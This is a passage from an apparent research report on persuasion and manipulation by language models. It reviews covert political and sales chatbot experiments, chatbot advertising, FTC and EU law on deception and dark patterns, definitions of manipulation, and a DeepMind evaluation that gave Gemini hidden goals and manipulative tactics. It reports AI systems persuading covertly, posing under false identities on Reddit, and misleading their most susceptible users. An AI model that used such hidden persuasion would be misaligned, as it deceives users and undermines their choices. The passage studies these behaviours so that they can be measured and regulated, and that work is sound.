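The attention argument is much weaker for a system that people open by choice. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily. Some ask for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who was undecided in the mayoral primary and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for advice. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Nothing suggests a hidden motive, but she had chosen the topic herself and gave Claude the attention that campaign chatbots lack.

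Requests for voting recommendations are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation.

The covert political assistant was held back by having few chances to bring up politics. A covert sales assistant would hardly have this problem, because everyone who opens a shopping assistant has already raised the subject of buying something. In the bookshop experiment, telling the model to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. Participants were paid to take part, but real shoppers also arrive wanting a recommendation.

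Multiplying reach, engagement and effect shows how much this matters. Suppose each of three systems reaches a million people. The first is a campaign chatbot that gets replies from 1% of the people it texts, and 15% of those who reply stay for a proper conversation. The second is a covert political assistant, and half of its users hear its argument. The third is a shopping assistant that a tenth of its users consult about some product during a month. The table uses about half of each measured effect because these users may hold firmer opinions and pay less attention than the people in the experiments.

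| System | People reached | Share who engage | Effect on those who engage | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot | 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 10 points | 150 |
| Covert political assistant | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 point | 5,000 |
| Shopping assistant | 1,000,000 | 10% | 17 points | 17,000 |

The campaign chatbot has a strong effect on the very few people it reaches. The covert assistant has about a tenth of the effect per person but reaches so many more people that it changes about 33 times as many votes. The 33-fold estimate is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the covert assistant's effect on support for a monthly payment included zero, and halving that effect to estimate the effect on votes is a guess.

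By the same multiplication, doubling the chatbot's persuasive effect through training would add 150 votes, while raising the reply rate from 1% to 5% would add 600. A campaign that ran split tests would therefore do better to work on the first text. Hopkins and Upworthy's editors faced the same problem with headlines, and the campaign would be tempted, as they were, to promise more in the first text than the later messages deliver.

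### Whether covert influence would be noticed

Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Some used false identities, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The experiment is a counterexample of a sort to Tadepalli's doubt that anyone changes their mind because of a stray remark from an unknown account. Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen effective AI persuasion online, but this is a poor test because people recognize only the clumsy attempts.

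Linch thinks the experiment was unethical but more realistic for that reason, since harmful real-world persuasion will also be unfair. The experiment shows that a model can persuade unpaid people who don't know they are talking to a model. But the forum's members had come to be argued with, so the result is consistent with the view that persuasion is limited mainly by attention.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could look for it. An auditor who read 100 random conversations from their covert group would expect to find three or four mentions of basic income, each looking like an ordinary remark. The auditor could expose the pattern by sending identical prompts to the altered assistant and an unaltered copy. But outside auditors seldom have an unaltered copy, so they would have to compare the chatbot's answers with those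 of its rivals or with its own earlier ones, which differ for many reasons unrelated to persuasion.

Someone other than the company that runs a chatbot can influence people through it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a study in which researchers asked chatbots about the two candidates in Georgia's Senate race. The chatbots repeatedly cited Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled. A campaign could split-test its pages to see which versions chatbots quote, and so reach voters who would never answer a text message.

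### Advertising inside chatbots

Several companies already sell advertising around their chatbots' answers. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, early 2026) lists Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. One question in the essay is how users would know whether a chatbot had recommended a hotel because it suited them or because the hotel had paid.

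OpenAI announced that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. They would be labeled and appear below an answer when a product was relevant to the conversation, but not near subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers would receive totals for proxy measures such as views and clicks.

In the bookshop experiment, the model's arguments changed far more choices than list order or labels did, so the rule about answers probably matters much more than the label.

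Advertising could still alter the answers indirectly. The conversation determines which advertisements are relevant, so a model that often steers towards holidays or kitchen equipment creates more advertising space to sell. A company that split-tested versions of its model and counted advertising revenue as a success could end up choosing such a model, even if no advertiser had paid to influence its answers. Bing's managers faced a similar choice when worse search results would have raised revenue. OpenAI said in January that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, which rules out one such measure but not revenue.

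An ordinary control group that sees no advertising would not reveal the problem, because its members would talk to the same model as everyone else. To detect it, the company would have to compare a model chosen using revenue data with one chosen without it, and count how often each mentioned something to buy.

### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Social media shows what can happen when software chooses who sees an advertisement by predicting who will respond. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (2025). In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In one document, the company estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. According to the documents,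 people who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system chooses advertisements based on users' apparent interests.

Advertising software can direct fraudulent offers at the people most likely to click on them without anyone intending it. Suppose that 1% of users click on fraudulent investment offers 20 times as often as everyone else, perhaps because they are in debt or new to the internet. Software that shows each user the advertisements they are most likely to click will show that 1% far more fraudulent offers than it shows other users. The simulated chatbots that learned to mislead only their most susceptible users behaved in much the same way, but they wrote their own messages, while Meta's software selects among messages that other people have written.

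According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to advertisers it suspected with less certainty. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the higher prices were meant to make suspected scammers less competitive in the auctions. He said the documents presented "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was rough and too inclusive because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

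Meta's objection to the revenue estimate doesn't apply to the point about delivery, but the documents don't show how much harm personalization adds. Some people who click on one scam would click on others wherever they saw them. Meta could measure the added harm by randomly selecting some of the users who click on a suspected scam, ignoring that click when choosing their advertisements, and comparing their later fraud losses with those of the other users who clicked.

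## Legal records: where regulators draw the line between persuasion and deception

A split test counts what people did, but a court hearing a false-advertising case also has to establish what they understood and whether it was true. Legal cases therefore document advertisements that sold well and misled people, a combination that marketers' records usually leave out. In the United States, many of these cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

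### The American test for deception

The ban doesn't define deception, so the FTC (1983) explained in a letter to Congress how it would apply the word. The agency treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim deceived anyone. It judges the overall impression an advertisement leaves, so a series of true statements can be deceptive. Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because many people read only the headline. Fine print often fails to correct a false impression because many people don't read it. A money-back guarantee is not a defence. Leaving out a fact, even one that would help buyers, is deceptive only if the fact was needed to prevent a false impression.

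The FTC judges ads by their effect on consumers who act reasonably, which protects advertisers from odd misreadings. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker doesn't have to correct them. Still, a reading can be reasonable without being the usual one, and an ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. When a practice affects or targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. It notes that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure.

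The last requirement, that the point matters to the decision, is called materiality. The FTC presumes it for explicit claims, for claims about health, safety or cost, and for implied claims that the seller meant to make. In its view, a deception injures consumers if they would have chosen differently without it. A split test can directly measure whether a claim changes what consumers choose. If the soap maker ran an advertisement with and without a disputed claim, and the claim raised sales, its own records would be good evidence that the claim was material.

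The soap maker's headline, "Half price until Saturday", is an explicit claim about cost, so it is deceptive if the offer continues the next week. If the deadline is real but exists only to hurry people, nothing in the headline is false and regulators would probably allow it.

The FTC also allows obvious exaggeration, because it assumes that ordinary consumers don't take such claims seriously. But it refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in one seller's advertising for a television antenna, because the phrase lent weight to other grossly exaggerated claims. American law draws much the same distinction as Hopkins did between boasts, which need no evidence, and specific factual claims, which do.

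The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. How much evidence they need depends on the product, the cost of getting the evidence, the harm a false claim would do and what experts consider reasonable. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must already have those tests. Evidence found after publication doesn't undo the violation, though the agency may then decide not to sue.

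This rule suits language models well because a regulator can enforce it without proving that a claim is false. In the simulated market, the model that described a watch case as silicone had no basis for saying so. A seller who published that description would break the rule even if the case turned out to be silicone.

The FTC is slower to act on cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie. This makes sense for claims about how a soap smells, but not for a product like Liquozone, whose buyers couldn't tell whether it worked.

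### Kraft's five ounces of milk

In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with advertisements linking the five ounces of milk in each of its Singles to the calcium children need. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but Judge Flaum explained in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992) that about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing and that most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

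The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that some also implied that Singles had more calcium than imitations. Kraft had changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" and later added a small note saying that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk, but the FTC still found the advertisements deceptive.

Kraft objected that the commissioners had decided what the advertisements meant by reading them, without a survey of consumers. The court held that the FTC may do this when an implied claim is reasonably clear. Flaum admitted that Kraft had a good policy argument, and that there was a compelling case for usually relying on outside evidence.

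Kraft and the FTC also disagreed about whether the calcium claim had affected sales. In Kraft's own surveys, 71% of respondents called calcium an extremely or very important reason for buying Singles. Kraft pointed to another survey, in which only 1.7% said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the lost calcium. The FTC replied that sales had risen during the campaign although Singles cost about 40% more than imitations. Kraft answered that the advertisements as a whole, not the misleading part, had raised sales.

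The court sided with the FTC, but neither party had isolated the effect of the calcium claim. A split test with and without it could have done so. If people behaved as they told the survey they would, a false belief that kept even 1.7% of customers could be valuable to a seller, because extra advertising for an established brand usually adds very little to sales.

Before Kraft's advertisements ran, a television network and Kraft's own advertising agency asked the company to substantiate the claims, and a consumer group later called them potentially deceptive. A senior executive recommended keeping the wording because the business was growing for the first time in four years, largely because of the advertisements. People made this decision, but a training process that rewards sales and has no penalty for misleading people would favor the same wording.

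### How a survey shows what an advertisement conveyed

When the meaning of an advertisement is in dispute, lawyers often commission a survey called a copy test. Researchers show the advertisement to people like its intended audience and ask what it told them. Some people will give a false answer whatever they see, because they guess, misread the question or already believed it. A good copy test therefore has a control group, which sees the same advertisement without the disputed element. The difference between the two groups' rates of false answers is the share of people whom that element misled.

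Suppose the soap maker's label says "with olive oil", though the soap is only 2% olive oil. The surveyor shows the label to 200 people, and 64 of them (32%) say the soap is mostly olive oil. Another 200 see the label without those words, and 26 (13%) say the same. The words misled about 19% of people, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 27%.

The result depends heavily on the control. If the label also shows an olive branch, and the surveyor leaves it on the control label, perhaps 50 people in the control group (25%) will get the wrong idea. The difference between the groups then shrinks to 7 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with groups of this size. A survey with this control measures only what the words add to the picture's effect, so a seller who wants a low figure has reason to prefer it.

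Much of the argument in court is about such choices. Andrews and Maronick (1995) reviewed an FTC case against the food company Stouffer. Discussion of the merits of the two sides' copy tests took up 40% of the Commission's opinion and almost 66% of the administrative judge's initial decision.

Surveys can also estimate how much a false claim helped a product. In an example from the National Law Review, 47% of the test group prefer a brand when its description includes the disputed claim, and 20% of the control group prefer it without the claim. The claim accounts for 27 of the 47 points, or about 57% of the preference. Researchers do the same subtraction with a no-advertising group, but here the control group still sees the rest of the description.

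Subtraction causes a problem when a seller exploits a mistake that people already make. *Church & Dwight Co., Inc. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics, GMBH*, a 2016 appeal decision reproduced by FindLaw, concerned a Clearblue pregnancy test that also estimated how many weeks had passed since ovulation. Doctors count from the last menstrual period, about two weeks earlier, so the test gave a lower number than a doctor would. A competitor sued under the Lanham Act, which lets companies take rivals to court over false advertising.

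Clearblue had revised its package to say that the test estimated "weeks since ovulation", which was true. In the competitor's survey, 16.0% or 17.3% of people, depending on how they were counted, still thought that the test estimated weeks of pregnancy and gave the same number as a doctor. Clearblue objected that many of them might already have been wrong about how doctors count. The court agreed that this was possible but held that it did not matter, because the company knew the misunderstanding was widespread and had done nothing effective to correct it.

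A court can therefore hold a seller responsible for more people's false beliefs than its advertisement caused. This matters for chatbots because a user may state a mistaken belief in the conversation. A sales assistant that recommends a product based on that mistake, without correcting it, takes advantage of the user's ignorance much as Clearblue did, and the seller's records would contain the proof.

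Tribunals have not set a fixed percentage of consumers who must be misled for an advertisement to count as deceptive. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, an appeal court said it would be hard to overturn an FTC finding of deception if the advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. The Clearblue court accepted 16% or 17%. Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence* describes a case about Havana Club rum, whose label led 18% of survey respondents to think that it came from Cuba or had Cuban ingredients. The rum's maker still won, because the label also said "Puerto Rican Rum" and the court decided that no reasonable consumer could misunderstand those words, whatever the survey found.

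Evidence that a company meant to deceive shoppers can make up for weak evidence that they were confused. Clearblue's brand manager had written that shoppers would see "Pregnant" and "1-2 Weeks" on the package and "put it together". The court relied on messages like this in finding that the company had meant to deceive with its original package. If software had picked the same design because it sold best, no such message would exist. The package would mislead just as many people, but the competitor suing over it would lose one of the easiest ways to prove deception.

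### Unfair practices

A seller can also pressure people without telling them anything false. Under a separate test, the FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided, and if the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury (FTC, 1980). For example, one furnace company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services.

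This test comes closer than the deception test to the working definition of manipulation. The FTC said it would not second-guess people's purchases but would stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to free choice. It cited promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients as an example of undue influence over highly susceptible people. But it admitted that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and limited itself to practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury, which usually doesn't include emotional harm alone.

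The caution had a political cause. As the FTC recounts in a later document, the agency used its power over unfair practices so broadly in the 1970s that it alarmed Congress. Congress wrote the comparison of harms and benefits into law in 1994, and the agency hardly used the power for the rest of the 1990s, though it later began using it again.

### Designs that trick people or wear them down

Websites can get sales through the layout of buttons and pages rather than claims about the product. Critics call such designs dark patterns. Examples include hidden charges, confusing questions and hard-to-find cancellation pages.

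Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of dark patterns in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a dubious identity-theft protection service that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the button for accepting said "recommended", and people could decline only by clicking "other options" and then saying that they didn't want to protect their data. The aggressive version added several pages of information about identity theft, which people couldn't skip immediately, and a confusingly worded final question.

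| Version | Accepted the service | Sign-ups due to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | none |
| Mild | 25.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 73% |

The last column uses the same subtraction as a copy test and assumes that the designs deterred nobody who would otherwise have accepted. These effects are far larger than those of most wording changes on shopping sites. But the researchers measured agreement to a trial, and nobody actually paid for the service, so some of those who agreed might have cancelled before the first charge.

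The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not. A company that counted only sign-ups would choose the aggressive version, while one that also counted complaints might choose the mild version and believe it had solved the problem. When the researchers used these designs, raising the price made no clear difference to how many people accepted, which suggests that many weren't weighing the offer at all.

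In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles worked best, while messages urging people to act now had no detectable effect. That last result is compatible with the 1.5% average gain from urgency on shopping sites, because an experiment with a few thousand people couldn't detect such a small change. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that every pattern tested made people more impulsive about buying, but the shop was hypothetical and sold a single product.

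The FTC's case against Amazon concerned the same kinds of design on a much larger scale. The agency sued in June 2023 over Prime, a subscription that then cost $139 a year. It alleged that some purchase buttons didn't clearly show that they also enrolled the customer in Prime (Fortune, 2025). By the FTC's count, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options (another Fortune article, 2025). Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic.

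The agency relied heavily on internal documents. Willkie (2025), a law firm, reports that these documents often referred to "accidental" sign-ups and that employees had asked for a fix. Some employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also alleged that executives slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes hurt the company's results. In 2022, Business Insider had reported from leaked documents that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Iliad's introduction in 2017. Other causes may have contributed to that fall, since the comparison is over time, but it shows how a company's figures can improve because customers can't find how to cancel.

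Amazon argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers. Even if that were true, it would be a weak defence against a charge of deception, because misleading a significant minority of customers is enough. According to Value Added Resource's *Amazon, FTC Agree To $2.5B Settlement In Prime "Dark Patterns" Lawsuit*, the judge ruled before trial that the sign-up process had violated consumer law.

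The two sides settled in September 2025, days after the trial began. JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* reports that Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion to customers and a $1 billion penalty, and to simplify cancellation. The company denied wrongdoing, according to Storyboard18's *Amazon agrees to $2.5 billion FTC settlement over Prime ‘dark patterns’* (2025). Because of the settlement, a jury never weighed the internal documents, which the FTC had selected to support its case.

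The refunds come to about $43 for each of the 35 million people the FTC said Amazon had enrolled without proper consent. A year of Prime for all of them would have cost $4.9 billion, nearly twice the whole settlement. Nobody knows how much they paid for memberships they didn't want, since some probably cancelled quickly and others used the benefits. Even so, a record penalty may not be enough to make such designs unprofitable.

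### European law

The European Union's main law on commercial persuasion is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading statements (including true ones that deceive through their presentation), misleading omissions, and aggressive practices such as harassment, coercion and undue influence. A practice generally breaks these rules if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they wouldn't otherwise have made. If a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts consider its effect on an average member of that group instead.

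The directive also lists practices that are illegal without any proof of their effect. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people into a decision. The soap maker's invented deadline would break this rule even if it did not increase sales.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers manipulation by AI systems and isn't limited to commerce. It bans a system if all of the following are true:

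- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

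The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to distort people's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also cover models that picked up manipulation in training without their developers intending it, though the word "purposefully" in the law might seem to exclude them. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because human feedback rewards them, which is how the simulated therapy chatbot came to encourage drug use.

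The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to weigh it and choose freely. The guidelines don't treat personalized advertising as manipulative in itself. In one of their examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because any discomfort it causes isn't significant harm.

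The AI Act's requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The hidden persuasion in the bookshop experiment probably counts as material distortion, but ending up with a different e-book is hardly significant harm. The 2005 directive fits that case better because it requires no harm beyond the distorted decision and bans several kinds of hidden paid promotion outright. The AI Act would apply more naturally to a chatbot that talked someone out of medical treatment.

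The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to cover deceptive interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization. It consulted the public in 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the national governments must then agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year, so the act does not yet impose any obligations on businesses.

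### Messages that pass the legal tests

A seller can mislead people with a one-sided selection of true facts, but this is illegal only when the selection creates an impression that can be proved false. Kraft lost because its advertisements implied a specific amount of calcium. A customer who read the bookshop assistant's one-sided descriptions might conclude only that one book sounded better, which is hard to prove false.

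Hidden sponsorship is easier to prove than one-sidedness. The FTC (2016) applies its deception test to advertisements disguised as other content, so a shop that hid the payments could be liable. Disclosing them removes that problem, although labels left most of the effect in place in the experiment. Better wording may help somewhat. When the FTC tested advertisements for foods with both good and bad nutrients, clear and direct statements about the bad ones appeared to work better than other disclosures.

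Copy tests also assume that many people see the same message. A chatbot may write a different one for every customer, in which case no single message has an audience to survey. The FTC can judge a whole course of dealing instead of one advertisement, so it could treat the system that writes the messages as the practice. But it would have to show what messages the system typically produces, and a few striking conversations wouldn't be enough.

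Older private law is better suited to personal messages. The FTC's 1983 letter cites the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under the *Restatement*, a fact is material if the speaker knows that the listener is likely to consider it important, even if most people wouldn't. A chatbot that has learned someone's fears over months of conversation could have this kind of knowledge.

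The FTC's test for unfairness covers a small harm to many people, but such a harm is even harder to detect. Suppose an assistant steers 2% of purchases to a product that is worth $5 less to the buyer. The average loss is 10 cents per purchase, or $5 million over 50 million purchases. Buyers who lose $5 have little reason to complain, and they can't tell that the assistant would otherwise have recommended something else. The loss would show up only in a comparison with an unbiased assistant.

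The shares of misled people that courts have accepted, 10% to 20% in the decided cases, are also large compared with the share of people who respond to advertising. Suppose the soap maker's headline B misleads 3% of its 10,000 readers, or 300 people. A court might well find the headline lawful, because 3% is well below the shares in those cases. Yet only 40 readers redeemed a coupon, and all 40 could be among the 300 who were misled.

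Most of these rules apply only to commerce. The FTC can act against a false claim in a soap ad but not against a campaign chatbot's false claim about immigration, and American courts protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. The EU's AI Act covers political manipulation in principle, but a regulator would have to show that something like a changed vote caused significant harm.

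## Ways to define and measure manipulation by a language model

Most of the legal rules apply only if a message creates a false impression or does substantial harm, but an influence can seem manipulative without doing either. Philosophers have tried to say what else counts as manipulation, but their accounts disagree about ordinary cases, so a chatbot could pass a test based on one account and fail a test based on another.

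Suppose an online shop sells headphones and makes more money on its own brand. Its sales assistant is a language model instructed to steer customers towards that brand, and the customers don't know about the instruction.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as a hidden influence on another person's decision. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion openly removes every acceptable alternative, so in both cases the other person knows about the influence and can take it into account. People who are manipulated can't do this, which is why they say they feel like puppets when they find out later.

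The account works well for a case about martinis. You love martinis and plan to spend the evening drinking them, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. You would agree that this was a good decision, but Susser and colleagues still call it manipulation because your friends' plan shaped your decision without your knowledge. Openly parading martinis in front of you would have been temptation rather than manipulation.

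The headphone assistant hides its aim in the same way. A customer who takes it for a neutral adviser will trust its recommendation more than a salesman's. Customers don't need to know how every influence works, but they need to know enough for their usual assumptions to be correct. Smokers can guess that health officials put frightening pictures on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get people to drink instead, Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden.

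Guilt trips are a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who can't resist an open guilt trip has been coerced, and one who can resist but gives in has been persuaded by a bad reason. That reply can't satisfy a developer, because it would mean that a companion chatbot that openly begged a lonely user not to log off was not manipulating anyone.

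### Bypassing reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would be a clear case. A warning that your car is about to crash is not manipulative, even if it affects you strongly.

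This account also counts open guilt trips as manipulation. Cass Sunstein gives an example in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He says that he worked on his book about manipulation for 15 years, that he will be dispirited if people dislike it, and that he has two children and two dogs. He then points out that he has just manipulated his audience. He made the appeal openly, but it gave nobody a reason to think the book was good.

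The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply. Few people deliberate much over a $60 pair of headphones, and the definition doesn't settle how much they should. Sunstein himself also raises a counterexample. Some judgements, such as being attracted to a food or a person, are properly made without deliberation, but someone who uses a vivid picture to change such an attraction may still be manipulating.

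Other cases suggest that the account is too broad, because it includes behavior that few people would call manipulative. The encyclopedia entry gives two examples. Graphic films about texting while driving work mainly through fear, and people dress up for a date to make an impression that one evening's clothes can't justify.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals, and compares this to adjusting psychological levers. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation.

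On this account, one emotional appeal can be manipulative while another that looks like it is not. You aren't manipulating a friend if you describe a famine vividly so that they give it the weight it deserves, but you are manipulating your partner if you remind her of her worry about losing her job to win an argument about where to spend the holidays. Noggle also counts an advertisement as manipulative if it contains no lies but is meant to create the impression that a car will make its owner young and attractive.

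Noggle judges the ideal by what the influencer believes, just as a lie depends on what the liar believes. Gillian Brock offered the counterexample of an advertiser who uses emotional techniques but sincerely believes in the product. Noggle accepts that this advertiser isn't manipulating anyone. Relying on the influencer's beliefs is a bigger problem for language models, because nobody can say with confidence what a model believes is best for a customer, or whether it believes anything in the relevant sense.

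The accounts give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reflection | Faulty mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends secretly post accurate articles | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot openly uses a guilt trip | No | Yes | Yes, if it means to cause undeserved guilt |
| A sincere advertiser stirs emotions | Not if the aim is obvious | Often | No |

Later definitions are meant to fill these gaps. Noggle's 2025 revision defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Michael Klenk instead defines it by the influencer's carelessness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a manipulator disregards whether their method shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk's definition fits a model trained on sales unusually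 well, since the training rewards whatever sells, whether or not it gives the customer a reason to buy. But the definition would probably also cover most advertising jingles.

Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation cannot be strictly defined because it is a cluster of features that cases share to different degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. A developer can follow her advice by measuring secrecy, false beliefs, pressure and bad choices separately.

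### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) groups the features of earlier definitions of manipulation into four categories and discusses how researchers could measure each in an AI system.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If the headphone assistant is rewarded for sales, arrows run from its words to the customer's beliefs, then to a purchase, then to the reward. An assistant rewarded only when an expert confirms its answers has no such path through the customer. A system with the incentive may still not act on it, because its training may have been too short or its data too limited.

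Intent, in this sense, means that the system reliably acts on such an incentive. It doesn't imply consciousness. One sign of intent is that a system changes its behaviour to keep its influence. Suppose the assistant often says stock is running low. A developer could have it talk to simulated customers who say they ignore such warnings. If it switches to flattery and keeps recommending the same brand, the low-stock warnings were probably not an accidental habit picked up from old advertisements.

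Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether a system tried to influence them covertly, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

To measure harm, researchers have to choose what to compare the outcome with. A customer might otherwise have used a different shop's assistant, read reviews or bought nothing. The choice is even more contentious for political opinions, because people's views shift left or right without any chatbot.

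Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four features into a definition. They think covertness is probably necessary, so they face the same problem with open guilt trips. They also show why a definition can't count all influence as manipulation. For example, a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises is useful only because it changes what the student believes.

### Why persuasive success can't mark the threshold

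How far a chatbot moves people doesn't work as a general test of manipulation, although it would be much simpler to measure that and set a limit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation can protect users, measures manipulation's effect by the shift in their beliefs. That is reasonable when the experimenters have given the chatbot a hidden aim.

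Suppose the shop's own headphones have a battery that can overheat. An honest assistant tells customers, and 70 of every 100 who were about to buy the headphones change their minds. A dishonest assistant invents a fault in a rival's headphones, and 20 of every 100 change their minds. A limit on persuasive effect would stop the honest assistant before the dishonest one, and training a model to stay under the limit would make it worse at giving warnings.

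The same problem occurs in real conversations. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the standard model changed belief by about as much when it promoted a theory as when it argued against one, so we can't tell from the size of the effect which conversations spread false theories and which corrected them.

Checking for false statements doesn't catch all manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. An attempt can also be manipulative even if it fails. Susser and colleagues count manipulation as having happened only if it affected the person's decision, so they use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to have that effect.

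### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this distinction between attempt and result. It defines manipulation as persuasion that undermines a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper counts every such attempt as process harm, because it fails to respect the person's judgement, but as outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person.

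The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Two groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive the other. A third group read information cards.

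The table gives two of the outcomes, calculated from the published counts. The first three rows include only people who initially opposed the side they were about to hear.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
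| Agreed to give money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
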